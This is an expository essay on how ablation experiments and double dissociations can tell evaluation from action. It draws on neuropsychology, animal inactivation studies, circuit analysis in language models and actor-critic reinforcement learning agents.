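Research on memory provides a precedent. In the 1960s, as Davies recounts, the dominant model held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model because after surgery he could not form new long-term memories but could still repeat six digits. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned pairs of words normally. The model could not explain KF's results, because damage to short-term memory should also have disrupted long-term learning. The case shifted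 support towards models with a separate route into long-term memory.

If an evaluator feeds an actor, ablating the actor should leave the forecast intact, while ablating the evaluator should harm both the forecast and the moves. Suppose ablating the evaluator reduces the forecast score to 10 and the move score to 40, whereas ablating the actor leaves them at 95 and 15. Each score still falls further when its own component is ablated, so a single shared resource cannot explain the results. But the fall in the move score from 100 to 40 could mean either that the moves depend on the evaluation or that the evaluator component has a second function. Path patching can help distinguish these explanations.

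### Dissociations in networks without modules

Psychologists had used double dissociations for decades before researchers damaged artificial networks and found the same patterns in systems that nobody had divided into modules. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) describes the best-known example, a network that read 40 written words by converting spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. The network's "clean-up" neurons exchanged signals with the meaning layer and corrected rough first attempts.

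The network modelled two patients. One read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Removing connections from the spelling layer mainly damaged the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up neurons mainly damaged its reading of concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so the feedback connections helped more with reading them, and they depended less on the direct connections. Someone following the usual reasoning would have inferred separate modules for abstract and concrete words, but the network had none.

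Bullinaria replies that the two sites do contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, and that the dispute is mostly about the word "module". This seems right, and the case then resembles the Donkey Kong transistor. The lesions correctly revealed two parts with different jobs, but not that those jobs were direct mapping and correction. If ablation can impair forecasting and choosing a move separately, the underlying difference could likewise be between, say, slow and fast changes on the board.

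Some double dissociations in artificial networks occur because the networks are small. In a small network, one neuron's contribution to an output may exceed the sum of all the contributions, with other neurons cancelling the excess, so losing that neuron can shift performance in almost any direction. Bullinaria found many such contributions in a network with 30 hidden neurons and very few in one with 100. He and Nick Chater had earlier found that apparent double dissociations disappeared as networks grew, and the only remaining difference was that regular items withstood damage better. Bullinaria estimates that a reliable test can need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task requires.

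Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributed them to the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Somebody who ablates a thousand heads and reports the two that contrast most is sampling from those tails. Measuring those two heads again on new positions will show whether the contrast was a chance result of the original test set. The scores of all the other heads are also worth reporting.

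Bullinaria concedes one exception to his rule that large distributed networks do not produce double dissociations. If irregular items are common in training and regular ones are rare, frequency protects the irregular items and regularity protects the regular ones. These protections can fail at different rates, so damage spread over the whole network can produce a strong double dissociation. An experimenter comparing forecasts with moves should therefore match the test positions by how common they were in training.

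Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot "as an abstract principle, reliably serve to uncover cognitive structure", and that each case must be judged on its merits. Davies largely agrees, but argues that neuropsychologists never needed such a principle, because they infer the best explanation of their evidence, as other scientists do. On this view, the networks of the 1990s added rival explanations for experimenters to test, but did not refute the method.

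### Separations that single neurons don't show

The opposite error is to conclude from the lack of a dissociation that there are no separate functions, when the experimenter may have divided the network in the wrong way. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for separation at three levels, each more permissive than the last. They multiply a layer's activation vector h by a matrix Q, giving z = Qh, and divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder.

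At the *unit* level, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of whole neurons. At the *orthogonal* level, Q may rotate or reflect the space, so a block can be a group of directions that each involve many neurons. At the *linear* level, Q may also stretch and shear the space within limits, so the directions need not be at right angles. Each level allows every Q that the previous level allows.

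Saha and colleagues train Q so that each block contains enough information for its own task. They then set one block to zero at every time step, convert the result back into ordinary activations with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. They score the outcome with a dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is removed, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops when the other task's block is removed. Components A and B in the first table above would score min(0.90, 0.85) − max(0.05, 0.05) = 0.80. For C and D, the result is 0.30 − 0.50, which is negative, so the index is zero. A positive score requires a crossover, so it rules out a single shared resource.

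They applied this to recurrent networks, which update the same 256 neurons at every time step, after training them on 11 simple tasks. One task required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another required reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The results depended on the function that each neuron applies to its input. With softplus, a smooth version of the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the index was 0.59 even at the unit level. With tanh, which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1, it was 0.00 when they assigned neurons by how strongly each varied with the tasks, and only 0.08 with an optimised reordering. In the tanh networks, the index was 0.37 at the orthogonal level and 0.47 at the linear level.

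In another experiment, ten tanh networks saw noisy motion and colour together, and a signal indicated which one to report. A regression probe found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), yet projecting it out changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removing a 15-dimensional motion block at the linear level lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. So the small effect of removing the probe's direction did not show that the networks could do without the motion information.

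A map that can stretch and shear a space in 256 dimensions might create a separation instead of finding one, so Saha and colleagues test for this in several ways. In the motion and colour networks, the learned map had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with exactly the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The method also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share their main computation, where the best index at the linear level was about 0.05 with softplus and practically zero with tanh.

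These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produced the result. They don't show that the blocks function as separate parts of the network, since Q was trained to find a division the experimenters had specified. The 11-task networks may also be an easy case, because each trial involves one task with its own input signal, whereas a chess network forecasts and chooses from the same position at the same time. Saha and colleagues also report separations in vision and language models, but there they tested which items lie close together in each block and didn't ablate anything.

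One of the controls suggests a limit on how well the method could separate value from choice. The method could not separate an image's exact content from its category, because the content determines the category. For the same reason, no Q could separate the differences between action values from the choice of action in a soft-optimal policy. The overall level of value is a more promising target.

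### How specific language model circuits are

In language models, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections responsible for a task. They usually test whether the circuit is necessary, meaning that ablating it harms the task more than ablating a random set does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds two criteria. A circuit should be consistent, with much the same parts recurring across examples, and specific, meaning that ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does.

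The paper measured how consistent and how specific circuits were in five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. Circuits made of whole attention heads and layers of neurons were consistent. For a typical task, 78% to 89% of the parts in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, depending on the method used to find circuits. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

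Circuits made of individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered performance by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in the circuits for half of the examples.

Most of the whole-component circuits had passed the test of necessity, which compared them with random sets matched for size and type. But ablating a head or layer may harm forecasting far more than ablating a random one does and still harm other tasks just as much as forecasting, so passing this test doesn't show that the component is an evaluator. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so specific components can exist, and the method can detect them.

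Finding different circuits for two functions doesn't establish that they use different mechanisms either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for one copying task, changing only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuit also helped with common tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under the same conditions also returned different circuits. So if a search finds one set of connections for forecasting and another for choosing, the experimenter should check whether each set also supports the other function before inferring two mechanisms.

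That check usually means ablating everything *outside* a circuit, so the circuit runs on unnatural inputs. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits using the standard score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit that reproduced fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts scored higher. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors of this kind that they chose to test. Their measure of the better circuit also relies on ablation, by resampling, so it is imperfect.

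### Self-repair

All these inferences make what Davies calls the assumption of subtractivity: an injury can remove or impair components of the mind, but it can't add new ones, and the remaining ones continue to work as before. This assumption may not hold for brains, because they can relearn, and monkeys may recover soon after researchers silence part of the parietal cortex. A network with frozen weights can't relearn, but its remaining components can still behave differently because their inputs have changed.

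Ahmad and colleagues recount early observations of networks compensating for ablation. Researchers studying the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output. Other heads then contributed more to the right answer, and heads that normally push against it pushed less. A later study found that layers of a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, also compensated for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda then traced part of the compensation to normalization, which rescales the residual stream, and part to a few neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

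These findings suggest that some components act as backups, becoming active only when another component fails. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that much of the apparent repair comes from *counterweights*, components that always oppose another component's signal. When ablation removes that signal, the opposition disappears too, so the counterweight appears to be compensating for the damage.

Suppose a core neuron adds 6 points to the score for the right answer, and a counterweight responds by offsetting a third of that, subtracting 2, so the net contribution is 4. If an ablation removes the neuron's signal exactly, both contributions go to zero. The score falls by 4 rather than 6, so something seems to have repaired a third of the damage. If the ablation instead overshoots, reversing the neuron's signal and doubling it, the neuron contributes −12 and the counterweight contributes +4.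 The counterweight now looks like a backup that has switched on, but it is still offsetting a third of the neuron's contribution, as it did before the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues express this with their dose λ, where 1 is the core's normal signal and −1 its reverse. The contribution of a later component r is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what r contributes regardless of the core's signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. In the example, own = 0 and γ = −2. A backup that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line and then a jump. They measured the response at three doses in four language models judging statements true or false, and fitted straight lines. Of 81 later neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the effects of intermediate doses fairly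 well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models.

In the task about Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also followed this rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that a fixed response can look like repair, but weaker evidence that all repair works this way, since three heads did not follow the rule. The main experiments also covered only one type of answer, and their components came from a list selected for links to words such as "true" and "false". The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and many ordinary ablations fall outside that range.

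### What to make of a null result

If an experimenter ablates the suspected evaluator in the chess network and the moves do not change, the network may still use this evaluation to choose moves, because a backup component may be supplying the same information. If so, ablating both components together should change the moves.

Detecting a counterweight requires a different test. If the evaluator adds 6 points to a move's score and a counterweight subtracts 6, the two cancel at every strength of ablation, so a stronger ablation will not reveal the evaluator's contribution. The experimenter has to hold the counterweight at its normal value while ablating the evaluator, and the score should then fall by 6. The original null result correctly indicated that the evaluation had no net effect on the moves, but it wrongly suggested that the evaluator sends no signal to the layers that choose them.

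When later components cancel part of an evaluator's signal, ablating the evaluator could change the network's moves only slightly, either because the evaluator matters little or because those components strongly offset an important one. Comparing several known degrees of ablation, with and without the later components held fixed, can distinguish these possibilities.

The evaluation may also be spread over a subspace, as in the tanh networks, and ablating neurons one set at a time could then miss it entirely. An experimenter cannot rule this out in general, because there is always a more flexible map to try, but can at least show that the method finds a separation where one exists. Makou and colleagues did this by training small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the networks used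 different components for the two rules, and the circuit search then detected the difference in those six.

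## Control comparisons that tell a sensory deficit from a motor one

A monkey watches a patch of moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right by looking at a target on that side. After researchers silence part of its brain, it looks at the wrong target more often. It may have misjudged the motion, judged it correctly but failed to look where it meant to, or lost track of which target stands for which direction. A double dissociation would need separate readouts for judging and responding, but the only readout here is where the monkey looked.

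The pattern of errors helps a little. The stronger the motion in one direction, the more often the monkey reports that direction, and researchers fit a curve to this relation. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, use

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁s

where p is the probability of choosing the target on the affected side and s is the strength of the motion towards that side, with negative values for motion away from it. β₁ measures sensitivity to the motion, and β₀ measures bias. The invented values below show how often a monkey would choose the affected side.

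| | Motion towards it (s = 1) | No net motion (s = 0) | Motion away (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (β₀ = 0, β₁ = 2) | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Less sensitive (β₀ = 0, β₁ = 1) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Biased (β₀ = −1, β₁ = 2) | 73% | 27% | 5% |

When the dots move towards the affected side, damage that reduces sensitivity and damage that biases choices both lower accuracy from 88% to 73%. When the dots move away from that side, the less sensitive monkey makes more mistakes than before the damage, and the biased one makes fewer. But even a clear bias doesn't show whether the fault is in judging or responding, because a monkey that underrates the evidence for "left" and a monkey that is reluctant to look left can produce the same curve.

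### Separating the stimulus from the response

Each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite half of the visual field, and in many visual areas neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring places, so silencing a patch of such an area affects one region of space. The experimenter can put the dots in that region and the targets outside it, or a target in it and the dots outside. The task and the animal stay the same, so if performance suffers only when the dots are in the affected region, the problem probably lies in how the brain processes the dots.

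In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) silenced part of the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to motion, in two monkeys. They used muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing. When moving dots appeared in the affected part of the visual field, the monkeys' sensitivity fell by 68.5% over six sessions. In three of those sessions the researchers also moved the dots elsewhere, and performance recovered. Neither drowsiness nor a general difficulty with eye movements can explain a loss that depends on where the dots are.

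A further control breaks the link between the judgement and the movement. In the usual task, leftward motion always calls for a look to the left, so the monkey can plan the movement while it is still judging. In the control, a red target stands for one direction of motion and a green target for the other, and the two targets swap places at random. A monkey that has trouble looking left will now make errors about both directions of motion, while one that has trouble recognizing one direction will make errors about that direction wherever its target is.

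If the coloured targets appear only after the dots have gone, the monkey can't plan its movement while it watches. *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity* describes a test of this by Gold and Shadlen, who electrically stimulated the frontal eye field, a region that helps to control gaze, while monkeys watched the dots. When the monkeys knew where the targets would be, the eye movements caused by the stimulation showed signs of a developing command to look at one of them. Those signs were absent when coloured targets appeared in unpredictable places. However, Horwitz and colleagues found that the activity of some neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that controls eye movements, still predicted the monkey's judgement when the target positions were unpredictable. Randomizing the movement rules out a specific motor plan, but an area that controls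 movement may still carry information about the judgement.

The most direct test of the motor system is an instructed movement, in which a single target lights up and the subject only has to go there. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing part of the superior colliculus delayed instructed eye movements by about 50 milliseconds, so slower responses in the dots task would not by themselves have shown that the monkey was judging more slowly. A fixed delay would change only the response times, but if the monkey needed more evidence before choosing the affected side, its choices should change too. In a model fitted to the choices and response times, the estimated threshold for choosing that side rose by 31.9%.

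Damage may spare instructed movements only because they are easy. They are a more convincing control when the experimenter also includes judgements that an intact animal finds very easy.

Letting the subject withhold a response also helps tell a sensory deficit from a motor one. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* (2021), Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues trained mice to turn a wheel left or right towards the higher-contrast of two patterns, or to hold it still when no pattern appeared. A mouse that saw nothing could therefore respond differently from one that mistook the side. They used a laser to inactivate 52 sites on the surface of the brain, one at a time. When the two patterns were equally strong, inactivating visual cortex reduced choices of the side opposite the inactivated site by 35%, and inactivating a frontal area reduced them by 22%. The primary motor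 cortex was among the areas whose activity differed most between trials with and without a movement, yet inactivating it lowered only the wheel's peak speed, by 21.2%, and didn't change how often the mice moved. Measuring choice, willingness to respond and speed separately kept this small motor effect from being mistaken for a change in judgement.

The experimenter can also change the effector, the body part that makes the response. If damage causes the same errors whether a monkey answers with its eyes or its hand, the fault probably arises before the pathways to the eyes and hand separate. Most experiments have not made this comparison. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* points out that almost all the work on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a much-studied region, used moving dots and eye movements, which makes the region's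 role hard to determine.

*Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* describes an exception. Two monkeys chose between two equally rewarded targets, sometimes by looking and sometimes by reaching. Silencing part of LIP made them choose the affected side less often, mainly when they chose by looking. They could still make instructed eye movements to a single target, so the silencing seems to have affected the choice between eye movements rather than the ability to make them, even though a deficit specific to the eyes can look motor. Because both targets earned the same reward, the monkeys had no stimulus to misjudge, and the experiment did not test whether LIP also helps to judge stimuli.

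### The dispute over the parietal cortex

LIP became central to research on decisions because the activity of its neurons looks like a running total of the evidence while a monkey watches the dots. If one of the two targets lies in the region of space a neuron responds to, the neuron's activity rises gradually as evidence for choosing that target builds up, and it rises faster when the motion is stronger.

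Katz and colleagues compared this activity with that of MT using choice probability, which measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same every time. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. If a strong correlation with choice were a good sign of influence on choice, silencing LIP should have done more damage than silencing MT.

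Silencing LIP had no clear effect on the monkeys' judgements of motion. Over 21 sessions with one target in the affected region, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and bias hardly changed. Recordings next to the injection site showed that the neurons had stopped firing. The monkeys also gave early and late motion about the same weight as before, so they had not started gathering evidence differently.

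The same injections did affect performance on a control task, in which two targets flashed at random places and the monkeys could look at either. The monkeys chose the affected side 8.9% less often, and their eyes landed 0.36 degrees further from targets on that side. To check whether the intact half of the brain was compensating for the silenced half, Katz and colleagues ran six more sessions with both targets on the affected side, and again found no clear change in the monkeys' judgements.

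They concluded that LIP's decision signals are not critical for this judgement and may be feedback from elsewhere, but accepted that other areas could be doing the same work in parallel. They also noted that nobody had yet tested silencing LIP with the dots themselves in the affected region.

In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman made this comparison by silencing LIP in monkeys as they judged the direction of moving dots. The University of Chicago's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness is crucial to decision making* describes the task, in which monkeys looked at a green spot if the dots moved up and to the left, and at a red spot if they moved the opposite way. Zhou and Freedman placed either the dots or a response target in the part of the visual field affected by the silencing. Both arrangements impaired decisions, but the impairment was larger with the dots there. If silencing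 LIP had mainly disrupted eye movements, the impairment should have been larger with the target there.

This is good evidence that LIP contributes to processing the stimulus, but it doesn't fully explain Katz and colleagues' null result, because Zhou and Freedman found some impairment even with the target in the affected region. It also doesn't distinguish a sensory deficit from an evaluative one, since a monkey that can hardly see the dots will also misjudge their direction. To show that the damage impairs judgement, an experimenter would need a second task with the same dots, such as reporting their colour, that the monkey can still do.

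Jeurissen and colleagues offered another explanation for the null result, that the brain compensates. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, a virus had made neurons produce a receptor that silences them when the monkey receives the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged the direction of dots that appeared on the *unaffected* side, with one target on each side. The other two reported which of two targets, one on the left and one on the right, had flashed first.

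In the first 100 trials after the first muscimol session, or after a high dose of clozapine, each monkey chose the affected side less often than before. In the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys initially chose correctly on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other side. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by the 500th. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol, even though recordings showed that the drug still silenced the neurons.

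The bias was probably not motor, since the speed, timing and accuracy of eye movements towards the affected side did not get significantly worse. It disappeared because the monkeys had learned to compensate in the task they were practising, rather than through a general recovery. When the researchers offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side after the sessions, both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side.

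Averaging over many trials and sessions would tend to hide a deficit like this, but Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and between sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working for the surrounding neurons to take over more quickly. In their own experiment, one session with 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20 had no effect on behaviour, and the bias in the fourth monkey grew with the dose of clozapine. These observations support the explanation, but they don't test it on the task Katz and colleagues used. Jeurissen and colleagues add that the very visible motion in that task may have given the monkeys less reason to gather evidence over time.

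The bias was larger in the task of judging which target came first. In that task, the targets were also the evidence, and one of them was always on the affected side. This agrees with Zhou and Freedman's result, although the comparison is between different monkeys. The evidence so far suggests that LIP contributes to choosing between targets and more strongly to judging stimuli. Monkeys can also learn to manage without much of it, which fits Jeurissen and colleagues' point that an area can have a causal role without being necessary.

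### Finding the fault by modelling choices

The placement control doesn't work when evidence for a response comes from the same side as the response. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* (Erlich, Brunton and colleagues, 2015), rats heard clicks from a speaker on each side and earned a reward by poking their noses into the port on the side with more clicks. A rat that ignores clicks from the right and a rat that avoids the right-hand port will both go left too often.

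The frontal orienting fields are an area involved in turning towards things. Silencing them in one hemisphere at a time strongly biased rats towards the side of the injection, where they were right 52 percentage points more often than on the other side. On about a tenth of trials, a light instead of clicks showed which port had the reward. The silencing did not significantly affect these trials, so the rats could still move to either port.

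To find out what had gone wrong, Erlich and colleagues used a model that keeps a running total of the evidence. Each right click raises the total and each left click lowers it, with some noise, and the model goes right if the total is above a boundary at the end. They fitted the model to the rats' normal behaviour and then changed it in one of four ways:

- clicks from one side count for less;
- clicks from one side are noisier;
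- the total shifts by a constant amount towards one side;
- the model reaches a verdict normally but then reverses some of its decisions to go to one side.

All four can produce a bias, but they predict different errors. A constant shift should matter most when the numbers of clicks are nearly equal, because a large difference will outweigh it. Yet the rats performed at chance even on the easiest trials on the affected side. Reversals can explain this, because they occur however strong the evidence was. In the best fit, the rats reversed 52% of their decisions to go to the affected side. A rat that would normally have gone there on 90 trials out of 100 would now go on about 43.

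The next best explanation was that clicks from one side counted for less, but its log-likelihood was about 50 units lower, a very large margin, and it fitted the difficult trials poorly. So the fault seems to arise after the rat has weighed the clicks. The trials with a light show that it arises before the rat carries out the movement, which means it doesn't fit a simple division into sensory and motor deficits.

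The conclusion depends on these four possibilities being the right ones to compare. Silencing both hemispheres also gave a more complicated result. The best simple description was that the running total leaked away within about a quarter of a second, so the rats relied mainly on the latest clicks. The area might therefore help to keep the total, or it might pass a total kept elsewhere to the movement system. Erlich and colleagues favour the second reading, partly because of the results from silencing one hemisphere.

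In the same task, silencing the rats' posterior parietal cortex had only a minor effect on decisions about clicks, but it strongly affected their choices on trials where either port gave a reward. Silencing LIP had a similar effect on free choices in Katz and colleagues' monkeys.

### When the action influences the evaluation

These controls assume that information flows from judgement to movement, but it may also flow the other way. This is easier to test in an artificial network, where the experimenter can cut a chosen set of connections exactly. In *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, Wu and Zhou (2025) trained 50 recurrent networks on a version of the dots task in which the red and green targets swapped places at random.

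Each network had 200 hidden neurons, divided equally among four modules. Each of its two simulated hemispheres had a motion module, which received the dots, and a target module, which received the target colours. Only the target modules connected to the output. Wu and Zhou fixed this layout, but training determined what each module did. After training, the activity of neurons in the motion modules varied with the direction of the dots, and the activity of neurons in the target modules varied with the coming response, so the networks seemed to have one part for evaluating and another for acting.

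But the activity in the motion modules also depended on the action. The modules distinguished the two directions of motion better when the correct target was on the side opposite their hemisphere, although the dots were identical. Wu and Zhou had found the same effect in LIP neurons recorded from two monkeys. In the monkeys, the part of the activity that followed the animal's verdict changed with the side of the target, while the part that followed the physical motion did not. In the networks, too, the part related to the verdict changed much more than the part related to the motion.

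Wu and Zhou then ablated all connections from the target modules back to the motion modules. As expected, the action no longer influenced the evaluation. On average, the motion modules distinguished the directions as well as before, but most networks became much less accurate whenever the dots had any net motion. In the target modules, the signal for the coming response became weaker, began before the dots appeared, and no longer grew with the strength of the motion. The networks' responses depended less on the dots and more on internal noise.

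This seems to happen because the feedback stabilizes a decision as it forms. Neurons for a direction of motion and neurons for the matching colour tended to excite each other, so once the network began to favour one answer, the two modules reinforced it. Without the feedback, the states for the two choices were closer together and less stable, and noise could more easily switch the network from one to the other.

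Two controls make it unlikely that the damage came merely from removing a large number of connections. Shuffling the feedback weights also lowered accuracy, even though it kept their total strength the same. Ablating only the connections that fitted the learned pairing of directions and colours did much more harm than ablating a similar number of other feedback connections of similar strength.

Wu and Zhou also trained 50 new networks that never had any feedback. These were over 99% accurate on the motion strengths used in training, but did worse than the full networks on new strengths. Another 50 networks without feedback had extra connections elsewhere to keep the total the same, and they still did worse on the stronger of the new stimuli. So the task doesn't require feedback, but networks that had learned with it depended on it. Testing whether a task requires a connection takes retraining,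 because ablation only measures how much a particular trained network relies on that connection.

Evaluation and action are hard to separate with ablation in these networks. The two kinds of module had different main functions, and a probe could have distinguished them. But ablating a connection into the evaluating modules made the network's choices worse without reducing the average quality of its evaluation. Someone who measured only accuracy might have wrongly concluded that the network could no longer judge the dots.

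Feedback also makes it risky to read an evaluation from a probe, because activity that predicts the verdict may partly reflect an action already under way. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes a way to check for this in monkeys. The researchers measured how well electrical signals in two visual areas predicted the animals' choices before and after silencing the local neurons. Any prediction that remains after silencing must depend at least partly on signals from elsewhere.

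### The same controls in a language model

Suppose a language model reads a description of a chess position and then the instruction "Answer A if White is winning and B if Black is winning." After an ablation, the model gives the wrong letter half the time.

In a transformer, the experimenter can compare tokens instead of sides of space, ablating a component only at the tokens that describe the position or only at the last token before the answer. Language models of this kind process each token using only that token and earlier ones. If the rule about the letters comes after the position, the model has no information about which letter it will need while it processes the position. An ablation confined to those tokens therefore can't disrupt a letter the model has already prepared. It can still remove information needed later, so this arrangement rules out one explanation but doesn't prove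 that the component evaluates anything.

Randomizing the response means swapping the letters that stand for White and Black in half of the prompts. A model biased toward "A" will then favour White under one assignment and Black under the other, whereas a model that overrates White's position will favour White under both. An instructed response is tested with a prompt such as "Answer B", which requires no judgement. Changing the effector means asking for the words "White" or "Black" instead of a letter. The model should also answer another question about the same position, such as whose turn it is, to check that the ablation hasn't stopped it from reading the position.

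For an idealized model, the table shows the expected percentage of correct answers after completely ablating a component that has only one job. Guessing gives 50%.

| Job of the ablated component | Who is winning? (letter) | Whose turn is it? (letter) | Who is winning? (word) | Give the letter named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the position | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Estimating who is winning | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
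| Matching the verdict to a letter | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Producing the letters | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The first column doesn't distinguish between any of the four. The other three do, but real results will be less clear because components often serve several functions and ablations are often partial. Giving a named letter and reporting whose turn it is are also much easier than judging a chess position, so the experimenter should include positions in which one side is a queen ahead. If the model fails on those too and still reports whose turn it is, difficulty is a less likely explanation.

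Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys compensated gradually, but a language model with frozen weights can't, so an ablation should have the same effect on the first hundred separate prompts as on the last hundred. Self-repair, in which later components make up for the ablated one, can still hide a deficit from the first prompt. The experimenter should therefore test for self-repair by holding later components fixed, not by looking for an early deficit that fades.

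Action can also affect evaluation once the model writes a word, because that word becomes part of its input and every layer can respond to it. This can't happen while the model processes a single token, because information then passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If the model writes "White has the stronger attack" before giving its letter, an estimate read from its activations after that sentence may partly reflect the sentence itself. To control for this, the experimenter can read the estimate before the model writes anything, or supply the same written sentence in both the normal and the ablated run.

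## Value heads and critics in reinforcement learning agents

Many reinforcement learning agents have a separate output for evaluation, a critic or value head, which produces a number that an experimenter can read alongside the action. A language model, by contrast, has to write its judgement as tokens. Evaluating and acting should therefore be easier to separate in these agents than in most networks. But what an ablation shows depends on which other parts of the system use the number, and that differs between training and running, and between kinds of agent.

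### How a critic trains an actor

At each step, the actor and the critic receive the same observation, such as the pixels of a game. The agent draws an action from the actor's probabilities, and the critic outputs its forecast, V(s). The game then returns a reward r and a new observation s′, from which the critic makes a new forecast. The prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards.

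Suppose the critic's forecast is 0.5. The agent turns left and receives no reward, and the critic's forecast from the new position is 0.8. With γ = 1, the error is +0.3, so turning left went better than expected. The training algorithm uses this error to move the critic's forecast for the old position up towards 0.8 and to make turning left more likely there. If left and right each had a probability of 0.5, an update with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of left to 0.57.

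Most current algorithms combine the errors from several steps into an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action was than the policy's usual behaviour. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the common form

Â(t) = δ(t) + (γλ)δ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. They train the actor with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and limits how far one round of updates can move it.

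The critic therefore affects the actor only through training. Its forecasts are used to calculate the advantage, which is used to update the actor's weights. If the actor and critic share a trunk (the layers that process the observation before the network divides into heads), training the critic also affects the actor. The algorithm trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its forecasts and the rewards that followed, and this changes the trunk that the actor depends on.

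### Deleting the value head

When the trained agent runs, the observation passes through the trunk to the policy head, whose output determines the action. The value head still computes a forecast, but nothing uses it. Ablating the value head therefore changes no action, whatever replacement value the experimenter chooses.

This null result is certain before anyone runs the experiment, so it can't show that the agent chooses without evaluating. The trunk may contain an estimate of how well things are going that both the policy head and the value head use. Deleting the value head would then remove only one output based on that estimate and leave the estimate itself available to the policy head.

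Deleting the value head during training does change what the agent learns, for up to three reasons.

Without a critic, the updates become noisier. Suppose two equally likely actions earn 10 and 11 points. A critic that forecasts 10.5 gives them advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, so every update makes the better action more likely. Without the critic, the advantages are 10 and 11, so every update makes the action just taken more likely, even if it was the worse one. The average update is the same, but individual updates are about twenty times as large, and learning depends on their cancelling out.

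Rewards that arrive late may also count for too little. If V is always zero, each δ is just the reward at that step, and the advantage formula multiplies a reward k steps away by (γλ)ᵏ. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for 7% of its size, compared with 95% under the discount alone. An accurate critic prevents this because its forecast rises as soon as the agent makes progress towards the reward.

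If the trunk is shared, it also loses the training signal from the critic's errors, which may matter a great deal. Raileanu and Fergus report that Cobbe and colleagues tried separate policy and value networks in 2020, so that no value errors reached the policy network. The agents performed drastically worse in training than those with a shared network, and on many tasks they made no progress. Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to the policy's own training signal, which is sparse and noisy when the input is an image.

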